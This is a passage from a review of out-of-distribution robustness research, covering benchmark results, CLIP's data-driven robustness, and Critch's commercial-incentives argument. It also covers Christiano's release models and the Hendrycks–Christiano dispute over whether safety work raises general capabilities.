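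| Training of the network | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

Combining augmentation methods cut the error rate on renditions by more than 10 percentage points but left it almost unchanged on ordinary photographs, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. On ImageNet-C, a network trained with the same combination beat one trained on about 1,000 times as much labelled data. The methods that helped on ImageNet-C's artificially corrupted images also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, so tests using artificial corruption were not always misleading.

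The gains did not extend to every shift. When the same researchers trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best augmentation reduced it only to 55.4%. Distorting textures during training plausibly helps a network recognise a blurred or embroidered dog, but it does not teach the network what French shopfronts look like.

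The two groups' findings are compatible. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues confirmed that the combined augmentation had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Some methods beat the trend on particular shifts, but nobody had found one that did so consistently.

### Where the trend breaks

The tumour data in WILDS are the clearest exception, and they are also the closest to the hospital problem that motivated much of this research. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from a new one. Their ordinary scores would therefore give a hospital almost no help in choosing between them. Miller and colleagues found large differences between types of model even after averaging each type over ten training runs.

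The trend also weakened when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, with R² falling to 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that the noise in neighbouring pixels tended to vary together.

They also proved, in a simplified case, that many shifts affect all models alike. If a shift moves the data in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one a given linear classifier uses to separate the classes, so the shift barely changes that classifier's accuracy relative to others. The possible departure from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The proof fails if an opponent who knows the classifier picks the direction, because they can choose one to which it is vulnerable.

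Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can even become negative. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data include many features irrelevant to the answer. A model can fit the wrong labels by relying on those features, which does little harm until a shift changes them. The model with the highest ordinary accuracy could then be a worse choice for the new setting.

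### Adversarial training and its cost

In the standard form of attack, an opponent can change every colour value in an image by a small amount, such as 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, and chooses the changes that do the most harm. *Adversarial training* generates such images as the network learns and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This makes the network more resistant to such attacks, though Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that new attacks had quickly defeated many other defences.

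Adversarial training greatly reduced general accuracy. In the ImageNet-R experiments, it raised the error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1%. It produced the smallest gap in the table above only because the network became much worse on photographs. The adversarially trained network also made more mistakes on renditions than the ordinary network did. On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%.

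Results on video were similar. Taori and colleagues counted a network as right only if it recognised an object in every frame of a nearly identical set. On one such test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet-R, however, one adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

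Adversarial training usually made models worse at the tasks developers used to measure capability, so it is hard to describe as capability research under another name. An operator of a spam filter or a security camera might accept that loss in exchange for resistance to attacks, but a company whose customers never face attackers would have little reason to.

### CLIP and the contents of its training data

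In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and co-authors at OpenAI introduced CLIP, the largest early departure from the ImageNet trend. CLIP learned to match a very large number of images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet. Used in this way, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

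CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its use of language and its training objective, any of which might have explained its robustness. Fang and co-authors separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) by pairing ImageNet photographs with captions and training CLIP models on the pairs. These models followed roughly the same trend as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and neither group came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Fang and co-authors concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause, and that the amount of data, the captions and the training objective contributed little or nothing.

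Within months, *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether language mattered. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 14 of the 15 models with the highest accuracy under shift had learned from both images and text. The best of them scored 0.87, while the best model that had learned from a large collection of images alone scored 0.79. But that comparison did not hold the images fixed, whereas Fang and co-authors did. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of captions themselves, although it was much smaller than CLIP's training and could have missed a benefit that appears only at scale.

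More varied training data did not always raise a model above the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy either. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet and then training further on the task changed the trend for animal photographs but not for satellite images. They suggested that this was because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new camera positions but not with pictures that are all taken from above.

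If CLIP's training data explain its success, part of that success may not be robustness to the unfamiliar, since sketches in a test are not new to a model trained on thousands of them. Hendrycks and colleagues had already faced this problem with a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, against 57.5% for the same design without that pretraining, but Instagram contains many drawings and paintings. Users who have sketches to classify benefit either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for a safety case about conditions that nobody foresaw.

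### Whether the tests still separate models

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C had stopped measuring OOD robustness for models trained on images from the web. They easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a large public collection of such images, and scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. *LAION-C* replaced ImageNet-C's corruptions with six stranger ones, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. On this new benchmark, nine models' scores had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other common tests.

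One large network correctly classified 99.8% of ordinary photographs but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of stickered images. When Li and colleagues trained it on the new distortions, its scores rose to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. This suggests that progress since 2018 did not come only from models seeing the test conditions in training. However, the models made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspected that the models were using background pixels among other cues.

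An average score can also hide how strong a shift must be before a model fails. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increases the strength of a shift in small steps, and for some shifts the ranking of models changes as the strength increases. Failures built up gradually as snow became heavier, but most failures in a cartoon style occurred around a single strength. Larger models were more robust, partly because their ordinary accuracy was higher, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had found with much smaller networks.

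Misleading backgrounds and similar shortcuts remained difficult. On *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a test of such errors in models that take both images and text, the best model tested scored 37.9%. Special training methods can help a great deal with this kind of shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy 38.9% higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds, where a bird's usual background can mislead a classifier. Unlike ordinary training, its method used some unlabelled images from the new setting. Having such images was not enough on its own, since several older methods designed for the same situation did worse than ordinary training.

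### Does this make robustness research capability research?

Companies were already building larger models and collecting more data for commercial reasons. If these efforts improved accuracy under shift the most, robustness research might seem to have been capability research, or to have been made unnecessary by ordinary development.

More data of the same kind improved accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a thirty-second and a half of ImageNet, and all of them stayed on the trend relating the two accuracies. Varied data did more than additional data to raise models above that trend, and augmentation sometimes did more than either. But developers also wanted varied data for general capabilities, so it is still fair to say that ordinary AI development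 supplied most of the improvement on these tests.

The people who measured the improvement were not necessarily doing capability research. The work of Recht, Taori, Miller and their colleagues mainly produced knowledge about existing kinds of model, including the finding that many robustness methods did not work on new photographs. Taori and colleagues wrote that the benefit of varied data "stands out only through our large testbed". Without such comparisons, a hospital might have paid for a special training method that offered no benefit beyond that of using a more accurate model. Critics who attribute most of the improvement to scale are themselves relying on evidence from the benchmarks.

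This defence applies better to the measurements than to some of the methods researchers tested on them. A new network design that raises accuracy on shifted data only as much as the trend predicts is a general improvement, even if it is presented as robustness work. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of "future progress in representation learning" than accuracy on clean images, which would make it useful for capability research. Whether such by-products count against safety work became a separate dispute from 2021. The papers that introduced ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R did not cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although the Future of Life Institute helped fund the ImageNet-C paper.

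Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A larger network's gain on ImageNet-A is therefore not evidence of safety research, and the same is true of detection scores. In 2024, researchers measured how common such correlations were among safety benchmarks. Researchers can show how much of a gain general accuracy explains by reporting effective robustness beside the raw score. On data like the tumour samples, where models with equal ordinary accuracy ranged from useless to excellent, a buyer could have learned which model to trust only by testing them on data from another hospital.

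## The argument from commercial incentives, 2020

In 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that companies would make their AI systems robust without prompting from people worried about human extinction. If he was right, a researcher with that worry could usually do more good by working on something else.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a podcast interview, Critch objected to colleagues who said that self-driving car navigation was not really AI safety, and he did not deny that robustness research was safety research. He thought people had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, and wanted a separate term, *existential safety*, for preventing AI from causing harm comparable to human extinction.

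Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that solutions to the safety problems of existing AI systems could help with existential safety if they carried over to much more powerful systems. Techniques that failed to carry over, they wrote, could create a false sense of security. The report described 29 research directions, including calibrated confidence, but did not rank them. Critch published his own ranking five months later.

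### What the scores measured

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten research areas out of 10 on three criteria.

*Helpfulness to existential safety* is an estimate of whether people will use an area's results in ways that help prevent a catastrophe. It counts everyone likely to use the results, including people with no interest in safety. *Educational value* is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential safety would become by working in the area. *Neglect* is how far an area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, so a fashionable area can still be neglected if it has made little progress. The table lists half of the areas.

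| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (training systems on what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

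Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made essentially no allowance for other researchers' judgement. He used no formula, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 means little, but a gap as large as that between a 1 and an 8 needs explaining.

His robustness category covered risks from any system whose surroundings change significantly, and his reading list included the softmax baseline and ODIN, which detect unfamiliar inputs. The score of 1 therefore applied to both parts of the 2016 goal, performing well under shift and recognising failure.

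Critch's low score for robustness depended on how people would use the results, not only on its falling neglect. He expected interpretability to become profitable too, and forecast that its neglect would drop to 2 by 2030, yet he gave it 8 for helpfulness. He thought it would help outsiders hold companies to account and help rival institutions cooperate.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the post and the interview give roughly this argument:

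1. Companies need reliable systems in order to sell products, so they will pay for robustness research regardless of what anyone worried about extinction does.
2. Further progress will mostly let companies release AI sooner, and will do little to make the released systems safer.
3. Researchers in the area seldom think at length about society and human values, so they tend not to see the consequences of the technologies they help to build.

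Critch concluded that contributions to the area were not particularly helpful to existential safety.

He illustrated the commercial premise with a car trained to drive in dry conditions. When it starts to rain, the car should either pull over or learn to cope. When asked whether working on such problems was especially useful against existential risk, he answered "Frankly, not at all", because he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would ignore these problems.

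Critch expected the danger to come from externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. A driver, for example, benefits from a trip but bears only a tiny share of the harm from its pollution. He compared the likely failure to a huge medical bill that a patient receives because nobody checked the insurance, even though the doctor, the administrator and the insurer all wanted the patient treated and none of them was clearly to blame. He thought the public would hold AI companies responsible for obvious faults in their own products, but that nobody would be responsible for what many companies' systems did to each other and to everyone else.

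He offered little evidence that robustness researchers neglected such questions. He named a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations as the closest to what he wanted, and noted that it had only eight citations. The papers on detection fit his description, but how well a detector works doesn't depend on whether its inventor has thought about society. The premise is stronger as a complaint about which problems researchers choose.

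### Two models of a release decision

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, challenged the claim about earlier release in a comment under the post. He suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case better research would lead to earlier release without making the released system more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, and offered a simple model in which they release a system when its reliability plus its speed reaches a threshold.

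An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. In the first model, a company releases its system when reliability reaches 9. Reliability starts at 5 and rises by one unit a year. In the second, the company releases its system when reliability and speed add up to 12. Reliability stays at 5, while speed starts at 3 and rises by one unit a year. Suppose that in each case robustness researchers find a way to add two units of reliability at the start.

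| Release rule | Research gain | Year of release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 9 | None | 4 | 9 | Not counted |
| Reliability reaches 9 | 2 units | 2 | 9 | Not counted |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 12 | None | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 12 | 2 units | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The research brings release forward by two years under either rule. Only under the second does the public get a more reliable system.

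These are the extremes of a range. Suppose that ordinary development adds r units of reliability and s units of speed each year, and that the company releases when their sum reaches a fixed total. A research gain of g brings release forward by g/(r + s) years. During those years the system would have gained r × g/(r + s) units of reliability anyway, so the net improvement at release is

g − r × g/(r + s) = g × s/(r + s)

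Half the gain remains if reliability and speed improve equally fast, and none remains if only reliability is improving. If both improve equally fast but the company counts each unit of reliability nine times as heavily as a unit of speed, the system it releases will keep only a tenth of the gain.

That last case is close to what Critch believed. He replied that Christiano had read him correctly, and that reliability mattered so much in real decisions that it was roughly right to treat it as the only factor. He thought slower progress on robustness would delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would improve safety at the time of release.

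He added that he was not telling people to fear that robustness research might speed up AI, a worry that had become a separate dispute by 2023. He wanted people concerned about extinction to study the subject. The post had called its educational value moderate, but in the reply he called it high. He thought studying robust machines was good practice for thinking about how society, too, must survive changes in its surroundings, many of which it causes itself. This is a reason to spend part of a career in the field, even if the results add little.

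Neither of them said how valuable a two-year delay would be. If governments would use the time to prepare, a system with reliability 5 in year 4 might do less harm than one with reliability 7 in year 2; if not, the more reliable system is better.

Companies probably follow different rules for different products. An airline would not accept an unreliable autopilot just because it was fast, but OpenAI accepted worse calibration when it released GPT-4. Christiano's rule fits general-purpose chatbots better, because users can start with easy tasks and check the answers themselves.

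### When competitors spend the safety gain

A company can also use a safety gain to take more risk elsewhere. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model of this by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In the model, each company chooses a point on a trade-off between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so companies trying to beat their rivals may raise performance until the risk is back where it started.

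Suppose a company accepts a 4% risk of disaster, and researchers halve the risk at every level of performance. If the company keeps its system as it is, the risk falls to 2%. If it builds a more powerful system until the risk returns to 4%, the public is no safer than before. Companies that already operate at the highest performance they can practically reach cannot offset the safety gain in this way. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, and may not help at all when companies are already somewhat careful. In the model, total risk can even rise after a safety improvement, but only under assumptions that its creators consider unlikely to hold in practice.

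Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, described a related concern, which he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that behaves badly most of the time. As the system improves, it becomes useful enough to sell while it is still too unreliable to trust. Progress into that middle range could increase the danger, even though further progress would reduce it.

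Better safety research can also make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms always race if disaster is unlikely, safety advances slowly and their ongoing profits are small. When the likelihood of disaster, the rate of safety progress and the profits are all high, the only stable outcome is for the firms to pace themselves. Faster safety progress can therefore help make waiting worthwhile, which Critch's fixed threshold leaves out. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until release.

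These models show that releasing sooner is only one way companies might respond to better research. Their response depends on what rivals are doing and how much risk each company was already taking. None of the models establishes what effect robustness research actually had.

### The disagreement about which risk is larger

Christiano also thought that Critch had undervalued the technical problem. Critch had asked how anyone could know that an operation, such as handing a task to an AI system, would be safe a million times because it had been safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting. Christiano pointed out that research on out-of-distribution robustness essentially aims to solve this problem by ensuring that a property tested in training still holds later. He wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as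 a problem if they had seen it in training.

Testing can miss failures even when conditions stay the same. A system that fails in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent trials without a failure, but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. To have even a 55% chance of no failures in a million uses, a system would need a failure rate below about 0.6 in a million. If conditions change, the original 1,000 trials become even less informative.

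Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, also commented on the post. He thought the main dispute was over the relative size of the risks. It seemed to Shah that Critch expected existing incentives to mostly take care of robustness and considered governance much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking, and was much more optimistic than Critch about the governance that society would develop by default.

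Shah had put the chance of an existentially bad failure, in which AI systems try to do something their designers did not want, at 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. Strong commercial incentives were the main reason his estimate was not higher. Someone can believe that companies will do most of the necessary work and still regard a 10% chance of such a failure as one of the largest risks in the world.

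He also argued that robustness research would help with Critch's preferred route to safety, which was to show that public demands on AI companies were technically feasible. For example, a government might require that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers would have to specify which behaviour counts as deception, train the system to avoid it, and use robustness methods to make the training hold in situations they had not tested. By Critch's own criterion, this is a good reason to score the area higher than 1.

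### Failures that buyers do not see

The commercial premise is most convincing for failures that customers notice and can blame on the seller. A speech recogniser that misunderstands every third sentence will lose sales. The premise is less convincing for rare failures, which a buyer's trial may not reveal.

Suppose one diagnostic system makes a dangerous mistake in 1 case in 1,000, and a competing system in 1 in 10,000. A hospital tries each on 500 patients. The worse system has about a 61% chance of making no such mistake, and the better one about a 95% chance. In most trials, neither system would make a dangerous mistake, and the hospital might well buy the cheaper one. The company that spent money making its product ten times safer would have trouble charging for the improvement.

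The problem can continue after purchase, as it did when drift went unnoticed in Kopanitsa's four hospital systems. A hospital can't demand a better product or switch to a competitor until somebody collects the outcomes and compares them with the predictions.

In a comment on Critch's post, a user called Nisan argued that companies will ensure that a product passes internal review and does not immediately provoke lawsuits. That level of reliability may satisfy customers but fall well short of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

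### Failures that buyers do not pay for

Uber was the first company that Critch said would certainly not ignore robustness to changing conditions. But two years earlier, one of its self-driving test cars had killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. She was not a customer, so she had no way to pay for a safer car or take her business elsewhere.

Critch could fairly answer that software unprepared for jaywalkers was the kind of obvious fault he expected the public to blame companies for, and that no company can build a taxi business on cars that kill pedestrians. The car was also still being tested. But the company's incentive to fix the fault became strongest after the accident. Learning from accidents works reasonably well when each one is limited and investigators can find the cause. It protects much less against a failure too large to recover from.

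Extinction is the extreme case. Critch and Krueger quoted Jason Matheny's 2007 description of extinction risks as market failures, because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from investing in reducing them. Krueger later imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 8,000 lives in a population of about eight billion. The owner would almost certainly collect the money and never see the harm, and customers would have no reason to complain.

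Critch believed that the market neglects existential risk because the harm would fall on everyone, and also that the market would take care of robustness. Both can be true only if the robustness that customers buy is enough to prevent the failures that could lead to catastrophe. That may well be so for a delivery robot. But if an AI system with access to a power grid caused a blackout, the customer's losses would be a small part of the total, and the customer would pay for protection only in proportion to its own losses.

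### What companies have supplied since

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risks. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long run.

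Competition may encourage risk-taking even when the person who takes the risk also bears it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other and could choose an unsafe option that was faster and paid better. They often chose it, even in the version with the highest private risk. Participants who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. A simplified game is loose evidence of how companies behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-interest leads to caution.

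Companies do some of the research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. They found that company research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, while attention to issues that arise in deployment, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on health care, finance and false statements by models. Published papers leave out whatever companies do privately, so the real gaps may be smaller. Still, a company can put much more effort into preparing a product for release than into finding out how it behaves afterwards, when distributional shift causes harm.

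More direct evidence comes from AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development. Gains were moderate on one benchmark and barely visible on another, even for the latest models. Calibration was a partial exception and generally improved in the newest models.

Part of the problem is that an agent can be capable without being consistent. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. Given five attempts at a task, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. This may be good enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but it would not be for a bank that uses the agent to make payments.

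The agent results do not settle the dispute between Critch and Christiano. If companies release each system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, the released systems will all be about equally reliable, as Critch's model predicts. Christiano's rule can produce the same pattern if growing abilities make up for weak reliability. Slow progress also doesn't prove that companies aren't trying, because the problem may be hard. But Critch defined neglect as a lack of progress relative to what is needed, and by that definition his forecast of a neglect score of 1 out of 10 by 2030 looks optimistic for agents.

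### Rules that change the incentive

If the market undersupplies reliability, regulation is an alternative to asking more researchers to volunteer. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, described the existing rules for such equipment in another comment on Critch's post. Companies must document each step of development and quality control, including for diagnostic products that contain AI. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same rules to other powerful AI systems without waiting for new technical research.

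The effect of a safety standard depends on which company has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the product for a particular use, such as medicine. If a weak standard applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than with no standard, because the general-purpose developer can invest less in safety and the specialist has to make up the difference. Hospitals and their suppliers could be in the specialist's position when they build diagnostic tools on a model that another company trained, since they would be responsible for failures under distributional shift without controlling the training data.

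## Definitions that separate safety from capability research, from 2021

Critch had scored research areas by how people were likely to use the results. From 2021 Dan Hendrycks, co-inventor of the softmax baseline for OOD detection, and his collaborators worked towards a different test, based on whether a method makes systems safer without making them generally more capable. Adversarial robustness research usually passes this test, but much OOD robustness research does not.

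### Robustness as a core area in 2021

Hendrycks wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini of Google and with John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both co-written the 2016 agenda. They defined ML safety research as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail ...". Long-tail risks come from rare events that do great harm. They concentrated on problems that should get worse as systems become more capable, or that would become harder during the 2020s for other reasons.

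"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" puts robustness first among its four areas and divides it into adversarial robustness and robustness to "Black Swans", extreme events outside a system's experience. The second is the most demanding form of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. The paper's main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. In a more ordinary example, a self-driving car should ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each of these cases is too rare for a developer to collect many examples.

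This emphasis gave them an answer to Critch's commercial argument. They agreed that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but thought those reasons did not extend to the rarest events. Competition could also push a company to take shortcuts, as they said Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's customers cared about crashes, so the example shows that customer demand may not be enough to ensure safety, even in an industry with strict regulators.

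*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* asked for different tests from the ones most researchers were using. It recommended testing on "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy rather than mild ones, and simulating shocks that permanently change an agent's surroundings. It also asked for tests of *competent errors*, such as when an assistant that knows how to book a flight books one to the wrong destination. For adversarial robustness, it warned against concentrating on tiny changes to pixels. Malware, for example, can get past a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program.

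The paper put OOD detection and calibration in a separate area, monitoring, which aims to tell human operators when to step in. It called for detectors with few false alarms, because operators who receive too many stop paying attention, and for help in deciding whether an anomaly is a nuisance or a hazard. It also called for using detection to notice people misusing AI in new ways, which the standard image tests didn't cover.

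### Capabilities externalities

The 2021 paper was for academics, and its lead author believed many of them would not be receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, presented many of the same problems to readers who were already worried about that risk. The series kept nearly the same research areas but added the condition that research should avoid *capabilities externalities*, which are gains in general capabilities that arise as a by-product of safety work and might bring dangerous systems closer.

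The series' list of general capabilities included prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, efficiency, following clear instructions and being helpful, but not specialised uses such as climate modelling. The series recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on these capabilities as well as on safety, rather than rely on intuition about whether they were doing safety or capabilities research.

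In a plot illustrating the idea, image classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to detect anomalies better, and the points lay around a rising line. A researcher can improve detection by building a more accurate classifier, which moves the model along the line, or by finding a method that lifts it above the line. Only the second is *differential safety progress*, an improvement in safety relative to general capabilities. The reasoning is the same as for effective robustness, with detection in place of accuracy under shift.

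The line also gave some reason to think that ordinary progress would not be enough and that differential work was necessary. Extended to 100% accuracy, it reached an AUROC of only about 0.88, so even a perfect classifier would confuse many unfamiliar images with familiar ones. Extending a trend that far is speculative, and later models pretrained on more varied data might follow a different line.

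Hendrycks and Woodside rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and judged how it and general capabilities affect each other. The table gives their ratings for the parts of the 2016 goal they covered, with one newer problem for comparison.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Do general capabilities help? | Does the work raise general capabilities? |
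|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Barely | Rarely; on images it often lowers accuracy |
| Anomaly (OOD) detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Somewhat | Largely not |
| Calibration and interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | Often, but some methods harm it | Not by default |
| Making AI systems averse to power | 3 | 3 | 2 | They probably make it harder | No; it restricts the system |

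Detection and calibration do well partly because many researchers study them by taking a trained network and trying to get a better familiarity score or probabilities from it. Temperature scaling, for instance, leaves accuracy unchanged. The post warned safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, because it also rewards accuracy.

OOD robustness has no entry of its own. The robustness part of the list, which had two halves in 2021, covers only adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Woodside insisted that robustness differs from ordinary accuracy, and pointed out that Tesla had not solved the problem even with petabytes of driving data. That is compatible with the close correlation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, since a car can improve steadily on unfamiliar roads and still be far from reliable enough. But the correlation makes differential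 progress hard to find on the usual OOD robustness benchmarks, which may be why the topic lost its own entry.

Some adversarial research also fails the test. Hendrycks, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Dan H, wrote that training language models against certain automatic attacks seemed separable from general capabilities, but training them on examples that people write to fool them did not. Such examples also seemed to make the models better at language. In another comment, he noted that researchers at Meta had worked on human-written adversarial examples before Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, took up a similar project. He asked readers who called Redwood's project alignment research whether they would say the same of Meta's.

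### Hendrycks and Christiano, 2023

In January 2023, a LessWrong user posted *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the interview, Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", although people talk about them as if they pointed in different directions. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on learning from human feedback, replied in the comments, and Hendrycks disagreed with part of his reply.

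Christiano disagreed with Altman about AI systems that try to cause harm. He wrote that this danger depends on how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching the level sooner doesn't help. But he agreed that much work that makes AI safer also makes it more useful. His two main examples were robustness and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Some people in the safety community wanted to avoid such work to slow AI down. Christiano thought this would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays, and that the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

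Hendrycks answered that nobody had to make this trade. In his view, most research on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and transparency had no externalities for general capabilities, and neither did the work so far on honesty. He agreed that the ultimate goal was to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, but he thought researchers should not choose projects by estimating that ratio case by case, because their estimates would be uncertain and they had strong incentives to deceive themselves. He preferred a simple policy of minimizing externalities. He blamed an OpenAI alignment team's work on following instructions for making ChatGPT arrive sooner, which had drawn Google and many billions of dollars into the race.

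Christiano doubted that robustness research could avoid side effects. He argued that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any research that makes practical systems more robust will make them more valuable. He made the same point more strongly about honesty, because confident false statements were a major obstacle for a company such as Google.

Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable is not the same as making a model more generally capable. Accuracy on ImageNet is a general capability in vision because it predicts performance on many other tasks. Adversarial training improves resistance to attack but lowers that accuracy. If improving adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capability researchers would move into the area and safety researchers should leave it. On this view, a topic counts as safety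 research only while measurements show that progress on it is separate from general progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) later turned this idea into a formal definition of the field.

### Where they actually disagree

Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "externality". Suppose a new defence stops attackers from fooling security cameras and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. Hendrycks would count no externality, but Christiano would count one because more customers would buy the cameras, giving the maker more money to invest in AI. Both would still support the research, and their advice on adversarial robustness and OOD detection is nearly the same. Christiano doesn't think a commercial benefit is a reason to avoid such research, and Hendrycks had already acknowledged that safer products might sell sooner but considered the effect very small.

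These definitions give different advice about work that improves both safety and general capabilities, which includes RLHF and much OOD robustness work. Christiano proposed valuing a project as its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is how much safety progress one would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. He compared a project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The second is worth more if X is below 9. Ranking projects only by their ratio of safety to capabilities would favour the first, however little safety progress it made.

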